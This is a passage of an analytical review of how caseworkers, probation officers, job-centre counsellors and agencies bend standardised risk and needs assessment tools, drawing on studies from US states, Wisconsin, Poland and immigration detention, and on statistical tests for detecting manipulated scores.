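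These caseworkers did not think they were cheating. William believed the form was neither valid nor reliable, and that it would be wrong to let it decide what happened to a family when he knew better. Bosk cites a 2004 study by Loman and Siegel that also questioned how well Minnesota's risk assessment separated low-risk from high-risk families. But believing a form is inaccurate is not evidence that one's own judgement is better, and Bosk did not follow the families to find out whether the caseworkers had been right. She writes that some decisions to act outside policy struck her as sensible responses to absurd results, and that others were "quite terrifying".

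State A had already tried some of the standard remedies. It used a computer to do the scoring and gave caseworkers extensive training, along with written definitions and examples for each item. The eleven understood how the form worked but still disagreed with it.

### The caseworkers who left the score alone

The other 24 told Bosk that the form restricted them, and 13 of them were glad of it. LaTonya liked being able to tell a family that the computer had set the category, because nobody could accuse her of acting out of dislike. Porter described this protection, in which an official under suspicion can point to a rule. Keisha would spend half an hour to two hours on a risk assessment, even for parents who had been rude to her, because she knew how much damage a wrong answer could do.

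The remaining eleven disliked the form but felt they had to accept its results. Lila went through one risk assessment three times, looking for an honest way to lower the result, and found none. In one of Angela's cases, a father had bruised a child and the mother had a history with the agency. Angela did a separate assessment for the father, hoping he would come out as a Category III, but the mother's history still made him a II. In a computer log, Lila's and Angela's repeated attempts might differ from Matt's only in the final answers, since all three caseworkers returned to a form after seeing an unwelcome result.

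Even these 24 found ways around the result, usually by acting before they used the form. Keisha investigated a home with rubbish stacked five feet high, where two children and their mother slept in the living room because they couldn't get into the bedrooms. She had plenty of evidence for a finding of neglect but feared that the children would have nowhere to go, so she got her supervisor's permission to keep the investigation open, ordered a skip and helped clear the place. Removing the rubbish took three months, and she stayed on the case for six.

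Keisha controlled the result by changing the home rather than the answers. This isn't input manipulation, and no audit of the form would detect it. Other caseworkers arranged for a child to stay elsewhere under an informal safety plan before the investigation ended. So a strict rule about the score moved some discretion to an earlier stage, where it left less of a record.

Sometimes the form influenced decisions more than the rules allowed. Dorothy did not want to open a case on a mother who she thought didn't need much help. Her supervisor checked the risk assessment, agreed with the answers and told her to rely on the system. But the risk level was supposed to determine only the category of a case, not whether staff opened one, and only after they had found enough evidence of maltreatment.

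Bosk found that the caseworkers who adjusted scores were more often white men or people with long experience, while black women and newer staff more often said that the computer decided. She attributes this to differences in social standing, which make some people feel freer to overrule a form. This is plausible, but the sample included only six white men. People with less standing may also be less willing to admit to an interviewer that they break the rules, so it is hard to tell from interviews whether they actually adjust scores less often.

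Bosk's interviews also don't show how often caseworkers altered scores. The eleven were 31 per cent of the 35 interviewed, but the 35 were volunteers, recruited at training sessions and staff meetings and through colleagues. The figure is also a share of caseworkers, not of forms. Matt reckoned that he disagreed with the result in one case in a thousand, and William in about 60 per cent of his cases, yet each counts as one of the eleven. The interviews do show the order in which people did things, the items they chose to reinterpret and their reasons, none of which appear in a file of finished forms. Researchers have used surveys of officials to estimate frequency.

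### A state where the score hardly matters

State B used the same risk assessment under a much looser rule. Investigators had to complete it and were then supposed to weigh all the facts with a supervisor, but state policy did not tie the result to a particular action. Bosk interviewed 31 caseworkers and supervisors there and spent a month watching staff make decisions.

Most caseworkers didn't mention Structured Decision Making (SDM) when describing how they handled a case, although they readily mentioned other paperwork. They filled in the SDM form because the computer system required it before they could sign off a case. Christiana remembered that when the tool was new, caseworkers were supposed to close a case after two low ratings in a row, but that idea had since "slipped under the rug". Agnes, a supervisor, said that staff had usually decided whether to return a child home before completing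 the forms, which then served as confirmation. She also said she didn't have time to read everything she was supposed to check.

Felicia, an investigator in State B, estimated that the agency was staying involved with about half of her families even though their risk level was low. She could leave that mismatch between score and decision on the file because nobody objected, whereas in State A it gave caseworkers a reason to change their answers. State B's caseworkers may therefore have scored families more honestly than State A's, even though people paid less attention to the scores. They may also have scored more carelessly, since they had little reason to think hard about answers that made no difference.

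This is roughly what the simple model predicts. If the rater gains nothing by reaching the cut-off, b is zero and she has no reason to lie. But a comparison of two states can't show that the rule caused the difference. State B also had medical, legal and psychological experts whom caseworkers could consult, a separate track for lower-risk families, and so many other assessment forms that staff carried folders full of them. A few people there did take the score seriously. One supervisor used it when she thought a caseworker's feelings were driving a decision.

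Bosk and Megan Feely later published the comparison. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a university news article on their study, describes State A's approach as too tight and State B's as too loose, which the researchers call "the Goldilocks problem". In State A, some workers raised or lowered scores to get the result they thought was right. Feely thinks people are too quick to blame workers or agencies for a flaw in the tool. Its developers wanted staff to combine the score with clinical judgement but never explained how. A caseworker can discuss two conflicting accounts of a family, but it is much less obvious how to combine an account with a number.

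Workers in the tight state also pushed scores up by changing answers, even though they could have used an override. Changing a couple of answers hides the disagreement that an override would make visible, so allowing overrides in both directions would probably reduce the number of altered scores without eliminating them. *What Counts?* (Bosk 2016) recommends this change anyway, with committees of experts to review the requests. It also recommends that the form record how each risk factor relates to the current complaint, so that a parent's violent former marriage, for example, would not automatically add to the score.

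### Wisconsin: one score with three jobs

The most detailed account of caseworkers altering scores, Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), concerns a different tool. It reports a two-year ethnography at a private non-profit that provides child welfare services under contract to Wisconsin. Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings, of which 25 were planning meetings held early in a case and 55 were later consultations about finding the child a permanent home. He then interviewed 20 staff members.

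The tool was the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS, which has 104 items in eight areas of a child's life. Its designers meant it to help people communicate, not to measure or predict anything. A team would discuss a child, record its shared view on the form and use that to plan the child's care.

The state also ran the CANS answers through an algorithm to determine which mental health services a child should receive, what level of foster home the child needed (from 1 to 5), and how much the state would pay the foster parents. Higher needs led to a higher-level home, with better-trained foster parents who were paid more. Policymakers thought this would share out resources fairly. They also expected it to save money over time, because good care would reduce children's needs.

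Caseworkers completed CANS within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and then every six months. They got much of their information from the foster parents, whose income depended on how they described the child's behaviour.

Everyone involved knew that the score determined foster parents' pay, and the pay became the result they cared about most. Saxena and Guha found that one reason caseworkers inflated scores was to keep a child in the same home. Good foster homes were scarce, and children who move repeatedly tend to do badly, so a caseworker who feared losing a home would use the score to get its foster parents more money. Another reason was that caseworkers thought the basic rate was too low, and exaggerating a child's mental health needs was a convenient way to increase the payment.

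The third reason was pressure from foster parents. Caseworkers said that most did their best for the children, but some took in several and ran foster care like a business. These foster parents exaggerated the children's behaviour and tried to negotiate what they regarded as their standard rate. One supervisor said that a foster parent who had received $1,500 for the last child would demand $1,500 for the next, whatever that child's needs. Here the caseworker was giving in to somebody who might otherwise stop taking children, whereas in the first two cases she was using the score to make up for a shortage of homes or money.

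Caseworkers also raised scores to allow for things that CANS left out. It covered only the past 30 days of a child's behaviour, so it had no place for a predictable future crisis. One member of staff described a child who became severely ill around the holidays every year, so that a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," she said. This seems to me one of the most sympathetic forms of input manipulation, because the entry, though false when she made it, may have given a better idea of the child's next six months than a true one.

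### Learning to do it quietly

New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to change CANS answers to get a higher payment without arousing suspicion. Saxena and Guha call this gamification, and they think it was easier because caseworkers could see all the items. CANS has 104 items, so a caseworker could presumably spread an increase over several answers instead of making one conspicuous change. In State A, too, the staff who adjusted the form tended to be experienced. Caseworkers need time on the job or a colleague's help to learn which answers matter and which ones a supervisor might question.

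Turnover at the agency made this more important, because most case managers left within two years, about as long as it takes to learn the job. So a newcomer might learn the unofficial way of scoring CANS before she had the experience to judge when a child's needs really were severe.

Staff also altered scores to match the homes that were available. The algorithm might recommend a residential centre for a child with severe mental health or medical needs, but most centres had few places. Staff would then change the score and put the child in a group home or foster home that was not equipped to cope. All the participants said most placement decisions depended on which good foster homes had room. The algorithm did not account for this, so caseworkers had to make the child's recorded needs match the home they had found.

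The two kinds of alteration can bias scores in opposite directions. A caseworker who wants more money for a foster home has a reason to make the child look needier, while one who can't find a place in a residential centre may want the child to look less needy. A later reader would need to know which problem the caseworker faced then to tell whether the answers overstated or understated the child's needs.

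Because one set of answers was used for three purposes, changing an answer for one purpose also affected the others. Inflating a child's needs to raise the foster parents' pay could send the child to unnecessary therapy, at the expense of an already underfunded system. *Muddled Information* describes a similar problem, in which a second use for a score makes it less informative for the first. The agency's data specialists described several cases in which payments had kept rising because people were gaming the algorithm. Rising payments alone would not prove gaming, since some children do get worse, but the specialists knew the cases.

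### When a child gets better

Stopping the manipulation would not have fixed CANS, because honest scoring could penalise good foster parents. Suppose a couple receives $1,500 a month for a boy who is often violent. They take him to therapy, get him into a football team and sit up with him at night, and after six months he is much calmer. The caseworker scores him honestly, the payment drops to $900 a month, and the couple loses $3,600 over the next six months because they helped him. These figures are invented, but a supervisor at the agency said that some devoted foster parents were getting half as much as others who put in no effort.

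The rule also gave the couple's caseworker a reason not to record the boy's progress, since she might lose the home that had produced it. But if she left his old score in place, anyone using CANS to judge his therapy would conclude that it hadn't worked. The agency's clinical therapist added that children often behave worse when they first start to confront a trauma in therapy, so a rising score could be a sign of progress.

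Staff disagreed that they were cheating. A programme director said that policy is always contradictory and that people like her exist to make it work. "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm," she said, because that would mean they were gaming all policy. Saxena and Guha largely agree and prefer to call it "repair work", meaning the extra effort needed to make a badly fitting system serve families. The term fits the caseworker who planned for a child's holiday crisis very well, but it is less convincing for the one who gave a pushy foster parent his standard rate. A finished form would not show which of the two had filled it in.

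Raters with other interests may skew scores in the opposite direction. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinical therapists were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental health needs on CANS. Therapists are trained to spot these needs, but they are also paid to treat them. Caseworkers have to find a provider and arrange appointments for each need. The study shows that two groups of professionals can produce systematically different scores on the same form without anyone necessarily lying, but it can't show how much of the gap came from training and how much from money or workload.

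The research is stronger because Saxena spent so long at the agency. Over two years and 80 meetings, he could see the frustrations and constraints that people later described in interviews, and staff would have found it hard to keep up an act for that long. But only two of the 20 people he interviewed were case managers, the front-line staff who carry out the assessments. Case managers left so quickly that the researchers chose more experienced people, mostly supervisors and consultants. As a result, the research gives a good account of why the agency tolerated altered scores, but less insight into what a new caseworker was thinking when she first altered one. The paper's percentages are shares of the people interviewed, not of forms, so the 80 per cent who thought CANS had harmed social work practice were 16 people at one agency.

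### A tool that staff had less reason to bend

Staff at the same agency much preferred a second tool, 7ei (short for "seven essential ingredients"), which the agency had developed around its own approach to childhood trauma. Teams discussed and scored each case in seven areas, including the child's relationships, ability to regulate emotions and sense of identity, and the support available to the child's carers.

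Nobody's pay or placement depended on a 7ei score. Supervisors looked at how the scores changed over time, and if a child was getting worse in one area, they brought in a clinical supervisor and agreed on what to do. A bad score therefore brought help, but also more work. Staff scored cases together in meetings led by a supervisor or consultant trained in the scoring rules. The agency also linked each set of scores to the team's notes, so a programme director could see the reasons for a score.

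Saxena and Guha report that staff trusted 7ei and engaged with it far more than with CANS. Three quarters of the participants said they started from 7ei in all their decisions. One supervisor liked that it brought wandering conversations back to the child and helped her connect one problem to another. This use of 7ei is much closer to what the designers of CANS intended than the state's use of CANS was.

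We can't conclude that taking the money away solved the problem, because the two tools differed in several other ways. 7ei fitted the staff's training, they scored it as a group, and the agency had spent heavily on courses and expert support. Any of these might have made the scores more honest. Saxena and Guha say that 7ei led to better outcomes for families, but their evidence is what staff told them. And the tool couldn't help when the decision belonged to someone outside the team. A family might do everything the team asked, and the district attorney's office could still oppose the child's return because of a parent's past.

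### Comparing scores with case notes

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports mismatches between caseworkers' scores and their notes, which suggests that researchers could look for altered answers by comparing the two, without asking anyone. The scores came from WARM, Washington State's risk form, which is a good place to look because two of its strongest predictors of risk are hard to check. According to Saxena and Guha, these are the parents' cooperation with the agency and the stress of looking after the child. The caseworker scores both on her own impressions, with no input from the parents. The cooperation score also depends partly on how she has treated them. A mother who is curt with an aggressive investigator might be polite to a gentler one.

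A mismatch can also have innocent explanations other than haste and confusing items. Suppose the Pruitts' caseworker marks the mother as uncooperative on Monday, after a missed appointment, and on Thursday writes that she was friendly and helpful. The caseworker may have wanted a fifth point. She may also have scored the family honestly on Monday and learned more by Thursday. Or the form may have given her no way to record that a parent cooperates most of the time, and she may have thought the missed appointment too trivial to write down. William's colleagues could write identical notes about a father in treatment and still disagree about whether he has a current drug problem.

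Caseworkers also choose what to put in their notes, often with a supervisor or a court in mind. Rob, one of the eleven in State A who decided first, told Bosk that nobody read the risk assessment. When he handed a case on, his colleagues read his written report and listened to him in the meeting. A caseworker who wanted a particular result would have reason to make that report persuasive, and if she then made the form agree with it, comparing the two would show no discrepancy.

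## Other public agencies: surveys, interviews and official records

Interviews and observation showed how caseworkers altered scores. Surveys give a better idea of how common this is because they put the same questions to many officials. The most useful ones come from community corrections, which supervises offenders outside prison, mainly through probation and parole. Officers there fill in risk/needs tools, which estimate an offender's risk of reoffending and list the problems that contribute to it.

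### How many probation staff admit it

Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, surveyed front-line community corrections staff across the United States. They concentrated on staff who were required both to complete a tool and to base decisions on it. These staff mostly completed the tools when required but didn't always follow the results.

Miller and Maloney checked for distinct types of user with a latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who answer several questions in similar ways. Suppose officers answer survey questions about whether they fill in the form carefully, whether their entries are honest and whether they follow the result. If the officers who say yes to one question tend to say yes to all three, the analysis will put them in one group and the others in another.

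About half of the tool users were "substantive" compliers, who completed the tools carefully and honestly and tended to use them in decisions. The rest complied only formally. They filled in the tools but often made decisions that didn't match the results, and some manipulated the information they entered. Most of this second group's behavior was the kind of formal compliance that Gillingham saw in Queensland, so the survey doesn't show that half of all officers alter scores.

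Staff were more likely to comply if they believed in risk/needs tools, if their agency trained and monitored them, if they thought its procedures were fair, and if the agency seemed confident in the tool itself. It is hard to tell whether officers ignore a tool because they doubt it or come to doubt it because they have done well enough without it.

*Facilitators of Practitioner Adherence to a Risk/Need Assessment Tool* (2020) tested similar ideas on juvenile probation officers in one state. Leadership and office climate consistently predicted how well officers completed their tool and how much they used it, but mostly indirectly, through other factors. For example, a manager who takes the tool seriously may check more decisions, which may change what officers do. Checks on officers' decisions predicted some kinds of compliance but not others.

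Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers’ Compliance With Case Management Tools*, asked Australian staff more directly about misuse. They emailed 125 people and 75 replied. An official summary, Colorado Probation's *Probation and Parole Officers’ Compliance With Case Management Tools*, gives these results:

| What staff said they did | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|
| Completed assessments carelessly | About 33% |
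| Minimised, exaggerated or manipulated information | 25% |
| Made stricter or more lenient decisions than the tool recommended | Over 50% |
| Sometimes disregarded needs that the tool had identified | 44% |
| Frequently worked on needs that the tool had not identified | 78% |

Only the second row describes input manipulation. The third could include proper overrides, and the last is often what a good officer would do after learning something new about an offender. At least in this group, twice as many people departed from the result as tampered with the answers.

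A quarter of 75 is only about 19 people. Even if the 75 had been a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 15 to 35 per cent. Another 50 people didn't reply, so the share among all 125 could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if none of those 50 ever manipulated an answer, to 55 per cent, if all of them did.

Burnout was one of the strongest predictors of misuse. Colorado Probation reports that emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times more likely to misuse the tools. Schaefer and Williamson report odds, however, and a ratio of odds makes the difference in behaviour sound larger than it is. If 20 per cent of rested officers misused a tool, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.625, which means that 38 per cent of exhausted officers would misuse it, a little under twice the share.

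Staff who had stopped seeing offenders as individuals also complied less, as did those with longer service. The finding about length of service fits Bosk's State A and the Wisconsin agency, where experienced staff were the ones who knew how to adjust a form. Officers who felt they were accomplishing something had roughly half the odds of manipulating an assessment, but they were more likely to decide which of an offender's needs to work on without consulting the assessment. Perhaps officers who trust their own judgement see no reason to alter a form they don't plan to use.

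The survey can't show that exhaustion causes misuse, since a heavy caseload could cause both. If exhaustion is the cause, part of the problem is that careful scoring takes energy. A tired officer may just want to finish the form, unlike the rater in the economists' model, who gains something from a false answer.

Other research also shows that officers often put the tools aside. Probation officers in a western district had been trained to use actuarial tools but seemed to prefer their own clinical approach, according to interviews summarised by U.S. Courts. *The link between risk assessment and management*, a review of research on adults and adolescents, found that professionals don't consistently follow risk tools and that many of the needs the tools identify go unaddressed.

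### How far to trust an admission

People tend to under-report behaviour that could get them into trouble, and these surveys ask officials whether they falsify government records. Colorado Probation also points out that the Australian respondents were volunteers who knew the subject was compliance. The 50 staff who never replied may have included some with something to hide.

Others wouldn't think the question applied to them. Matt, the State A caseworker who went back to "fix" his answers, might well have said, even anonymously, that he never manipulated an assessment, because in his view he was correcting it.

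Like Bosk's figure, the Australian one is a share of staff rather than of forms, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose 100 officers each complete 50 forms a year, and 25 of them admit to altering answers. The share of staff is 25 per cent however many forms they altered. If each of the 25 altered one form, 0.5 per cent of the 5,000 forms would be altered, and if each altered 20, 10 per cent would be.

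Survey researchers can partly relieve officers' fear of exposure by having each one privately toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but the researcher can estimate how many officers have cheated. If 600 of 1,000 officers say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin, so roughly 100 of the other 500, or 20 per cent, were admitting to cheating. The method protects officers who know they have cheated, but those who, like Matt, think they haven't will still answer no when the coin lands tails.

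### Poland: a questionnaire with hidden answers

Poland has official figures on how often staff openly disagreed with a tool, which the probation surveys lack. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups called profiles. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, supporters presented this as a way to standardise assessments across the country and spend money more rationally.

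Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the scoring in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The questionnaire had 24 questions, and each possible answer carried points. The computer answered eight questions from information already on record, such as the person's age, education and time out of work. A counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Two totals, one for the person's "distance from the labour market" and one for their readiness to work, determined the profile.

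| Profile | Presumed chance of finding work | Help available | Share of the unemployed, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | Mainly job placement, with other help in justified cases | About 2% |
| II | Average | The widest range of training, subsidies and other programmes | 63–68% |
| III | Low | A few special programmes, which many areas didn't run | 29–35% |

An unemployed person couldn't appeal against their profile. A counsellor could override it but had to type in a reason, and a green on-screen message reminded her that the system recorded every change.

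The labour ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from unemployed clients, so that clients couldn't pick the ones that would get them more help. Some did try to game the system, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). But hiding the list also gave counsellors more freedom, because clients couldn't see which answers the counsellors ticked and so couldn't object.

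Counsellors had to interpret many answers. One question asked what people were able or ready to do to improve their chances of finding work, and the hidden options included moving house, working shifts and commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. Suppose a man says he would make that commute if the pay were good enough. The form doesn't allow conditional answers, so the counsellor has to decide whether he is ready.

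Another question asked what made it difficult for the person to take a job. The more than 20 possible answers didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills for one whose problem was hygiene. Counsellors also described going further, by making sure that a homeless person ended up in Profile III whatever the automatic score. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, while others treated the computer's answer as final or as one part of a broader assessment.

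Counsellors had little time to do any of this carefully. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. Counsellors probably skipped some questions because they thought they already knew the answers.

*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) added a representative 2019 survey of one randomly chosen staff member from each of 190 job centres. Of these, 82 per cent said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61 per cent said they got answers that fitted none of the options at least that often. These figures are better evidence that staff had the opportunity to steer results than that they did so. Two thirds of the staff also said that unemployed people had trouble answering some of the questions, so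 a conscientious counsellor would have had to reword them.

### What a low override rate means

In the first months of the Polish system, about half of the counsellors used the override at least once, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. This could mean that they nearly always agreed with the tool, or that they had found easier ways to get around it when they disagreed.

Suppose counsellors conduct 1,000 interviews and in 100 of them disagree with the profile that honest answers would produce. In 94 of those they choose answers that lead to the profile they want, and in six they use the override. The officially recorded override rate would be 0.6 per cent, the same as if they had disagreed with the tool only six times and openly overridden it each time.

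Interviews suggest the first story is at least partly right. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Instead, they worked around it in ways the system didn't record. Writing a justification took time, and the ministry might read it. Disagreeing honestly therefore took a counsellor more effort than giving a convenient answer, as it would for the Pruitts' caseworker.

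The ministry's analysts nevertheless used the figure as evidence that the tool worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found written proposals to rely on counsellors' intuition and treat overrides as a sign that the tool had misclassified somebody. There were hardly any overrides, so the classification seemed sound, but the analysts also knew that staff avoided overriding it. If counsellors were correcting the tool's mistakes through the answers, their corrections made it look more accurate than it was and removed a reason to improve it.

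Overrides probably became more common later. The ministry tried to encourage them, partly by adding a list of standard reasons to choose from. In the 2019 survey, 58 per cent of staff said they always or usually corrected a profile that seemed wrong, and 33 per cent said they usually or always left it uncorrected. But a counsellor who has already steered the answers will rarely see a profile that seems wrong to her.

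Some of this discretion may have benefited the counsellors. Job centres with better results got extra money that they could pay out as bonuses, so staff had a reason to concentrate on people likely to find work anyway. Counsellors could also see someone in Profile III as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for someone in Profile II. One called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of the third group. She didn't say she put people there to reduce her workload, but the incentive was the same as under SDM, where a lower risk level means fewer visits.

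### The ministry chose its results too

The designers of the Polish tool also worked backwards from a result. The ministry refused to disclose the scoring, saying that secrecy protected the quality of the measurement. Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights foundation, criticised the system as secretive and discriminatory and took the ministry to court. It won in April 2016, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues used the documents it obtained to reconstruct how the designers had chosen the points.

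To show that the tool was reliable, the designers used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises when the answers on a scale tend to go together. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. In a 2013 pilot, the readiness scale reached only 0.395, so the designers changed the points for various answers until alpha passed 0.7. They also changed the points on the distance scale, but by December 2014 its alpha still hadn't reached 0.6, the lower standard they had set for themselves.

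Changing the points in this way can raise alpha without making the tool better at identifying who will struggle to find work. Suppose people who speak no foreign language also tend to have little education. Giving both answers more points makes the scale look more consistent, even if employers in the area don't care about languages. In the final version, people got seven points for distance from the labour market if they knew no foreign language, six if they had been out of work for two years or more, and five if they were over 50.

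The designers also decided in advance how many people should fall into each profile. One version called for 20 per cent in Profile I, 60 in Profile II and 20 in Profile III, and another for 15, 70 and 15. They then looked for a formula that would produce those shares, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues call "torturing" the data. The formula didn't produce them, and only about 2 per cent of people ended up in Profile I.

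The ministry had said that the profiles would identify groups with similar needs, but it never used the data to find out how many people were in a difficult position. The boundaries between profiles came from a target instead, and a third of the unemployed lost access to most programmes as a result. A government with a fixed budget may still have good reason to decide how many people it can help.

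The system ended in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it because of how the government had regulated the use of personal data, not because of what counsellors had done with the answers. GISWatch counts this as a successful human rights intervention. Poland has since moved towards helping more of the people the tool tended to exclude. According to the OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*, a 2025 law requires job centres to reach out to people who are neither working nor looking for work, and to give them access to programmes.

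### Homeless services: asking again

Staff in Poland could usually settle the result in one interview, but workers in homeless services in North America have sometimes held a second. Many cities there keep a shared waiting list for housing and rank people on it using a standard assessment. The best known is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which asks people about such things as their health, their safety and how long they have been homeless. A higher score indicates greater vulnerability and gives a person a stronger claim to scarce housing.

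*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier interviews by Karusala and colleagues about how workers use such scores. When a client's score didn't match the worker's own view of their vulnerability, the worker would sometimes reassess the client to justify a match with a particular service.

Repeating the questions can be honest. The VI-SPDAT depends on what people say about themselves, and Moon and colleagues cite an objection from another study that very vulnerable clients can't always speak up for themselves. Many homeless people also distrust the services because of how staff have treated them before. For example, a woman questioned by a stranger on her first night in a shelter might deny any problems with drugs, mental illness or violence and score 4. Six weeks later, when she trusts her support worker, she might answer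 the same questions truthfully and score 9.

A man might also score 4 at first, then 9 after his worker tells him which questions carry points and suggests that he think about his "worst day" when he answers. This is coaching. It changes the client's answers, so the worker never has to enter anything the client didn't say. The two files would look the same, with a low score followed by a high one. Banning second assessments would stop the man's worker, but it would also leave the woman with a score that everybody who knows her can see is wrong.

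Whether a worker coaches a client or asks again, a specific person loses out. If forty people are waiting for ten flats, each person a worker lifts into the top ten pushes out someone else, who may have an equally sympathetic worker who scored them honestly. A caseworker who inflates a CANS score, by contrast, spends the state's money, and it is much harder to say who goes without.

The creators of the VI-SPDAT have since said they no longer support it. Moon and colleagues mention this alongside research showing that such tools are often biased against historically marginalised groups, so gaming was not the only complaint. No single tool has replaced it. Cities have considerable freedom to choose an assessment, and Moon and colleagues write that many still use tools like the VI-SPDAT.

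Toronto built its own tool, called STARS. It covers intake and triage, whether the client has the documents needed to apply for housing, and what support they will need once housed. Moon and colleagues interviewed 31 staff and spent about 60 hours watching 21 of them at work. Staff kept updating a client's intake record as the client told them more. This makes the woman's second set of answers normal, and no one has to pretend that the first set was final. It may also make a coached answer harder to notice, because changes are routine.

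Other places hope to avoid interviews by predicting need from existing records. In Canada, Ottawa and London are turning to AI to predict who will become chronically homeless. Workers then have no form to repeat, but they may have helped create the records. In Toronto, staff made their own quick decisions about what to record when clients were reluctant to talk or resources were short, and Moon and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to build a model from the data.

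### Immigration detention: changing the recommendation

Managers can get the result they want by changing the tool instead of the answers entered into it. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. It rates a person's risk of absconding and potential danger to the public, and it originally recommended either detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017 to conform to the Trump administration's policies. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said staff could still override the tool.

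Civil liberties lawyers used ICE's own data in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit they brought in 2020 over the agency's New York office. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47 per cent of the people it had rated as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 per cent. In March 2020 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the office's practice of detaining almost everybody.

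The new version of the tool doesn't fully explain that decline. The administration wanted more detention, and officers could already detain low-risk people under the old version, which they did about half the time. But the lawyers could make the comparison only because ICE changed what the tool recommended for low-risk people and kept recording who was low-risk. If officers had instead raised the ratings to justify detention, the figures would have shown a more dangerous group of people, and detaining more of them would have looked reasonable.

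In July 2025, ICE went further and told its staff to treat people who had entered the country illegally as ineligible for release on bond, even if they had lived there for years. A risk score makes little difference for anyone covered by that instruction. Many federal judges rejected ICE's reading of the law that year. They could reject it fairly directly because ICE had put the policy in a legal instruction, whereas it had made the 2017 change in a computer program's settings.

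### For a client or for a policy

Suppose the Pruitts' caseworker leaves their score at 4, but the agency lowers the cut-off for opening a case from 5 to 4. The agency then opens the case she wanted without her exaggerating any item. It also opens a case on every other family that scored 4, including families whose caseworkers thought they were doing fine.

A change like this affects many more people than one caseworker could, and the usual checks won't find it. A supervisor who compared the forms with the case notes would see accurate answers, and two raters scoring the same family would agree. Somebody would notice only if they knew the tool had changed or compared its recommendations before and after. The Polish and American changes came to light through a court case and a reporter's questions. By contrast, a second rater reading the Pruitts' file could question one caseworker's answer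 about cooperation without any special access.

Agencies have to set a cut-off somewhere and may have good reasons to move it, such as new research or a shortage of staff. Moving it isn't bending the tool if they say what they did and the result still depends on what the tool is supposed to measure. The Polish ministry kept its scoring secret and fitted it to shares it had chosen beforehand. ICE's tool still rated people's risk, but even the lowest rating could no longer lead to a recommendation for release.

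Front-line workers and organisations can each bend a tool in people's favour or against them. Homeless-service workers used a second assessment to get people housed. Some Polish counsellors gave people the profile they hoped for, but others assigned homeless people to the profile with almost no help. ICE's managers made it harder to get out of detention, but an agency could just as well adjust a tool to let more people qualify for help.

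The more dependable difference is how each side can respond to the other. Managers who dislike what their staff are doing can retrain them, check their files or take the form away. Staff who dislike what managers have done to a tool can get around it by altering their answers only if some set of answers still produces the result they want. In State A such answers nearly always existed, and Matt could find them. No answers would make the ICE program recommend release, so an officer who wanted that result could only override the program under her own name.

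## Statistical traces in administrative records

Surveys and interviews only reveal what officials are willing to admit, and people like Matt don't think they have anything to admit. But agencies also keep millions of finished scores. A large collection of forms can reveal bending that a single form rarely shows, because raters who aim for the same cut-off distort the scores around it in the same way.

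### Looking for a jump at the cut-off

Poverty, risk and creditworthiness vary gradually across a large population. If 10,000 households score between 45 and 46 on a poverty index and 10,100 score between 46 and 47, we would expect roughly 10,200 between 47 and 48. If there are only 6,000, and 47 is the highest score that qualifies a household for free health insurance, somebody has probably been manipulating scores.

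Economists usually check for this with the density test. In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, McCrary (2007) explains the test with an imaginary drug trial. A doctor randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give the drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If the patients find out, some will move to room A, and the doctor can tell from the crowding there without seeing anyone move.

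To run the test, a researcher counts the cases in many narrow bands of the score, none of which straddles the cut-off. She fits one smooth line through the counts below the cut-off and another through the counts above it, giving most weight to the bands nearest the cut-off. She then compares the heights of the two lines at the cut-off. McCrary measures the gap as a difference in logarithms, so if one line is at 40 cases and the other at 60, the gap is ln 60 − ln 40, or about 0.41. If chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1, it is very unlikely to explain one of 0.41.

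*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) gives the classic example of an exam, where a grader might lift a pupil over the pass mark. McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In elections to the US House of Representatives, the Democratic share of the vote showed no jump at 50 per cent, which makes sense because nobody can precisely control thousands of secret ballots. He found strong evidence of a jump in the House's own votes on bills, where members vote publicly and can make deals beforehand. That jump could arise without anyone miscounting a vote. A jump is therefore a sign that people could control which side of the line a result fell on, which they can sometimes do honestly. Keisha, the caseworker who cleared the rubbish from a family's home before she finished her investigation, could likewise affect the result without giving a false answer.

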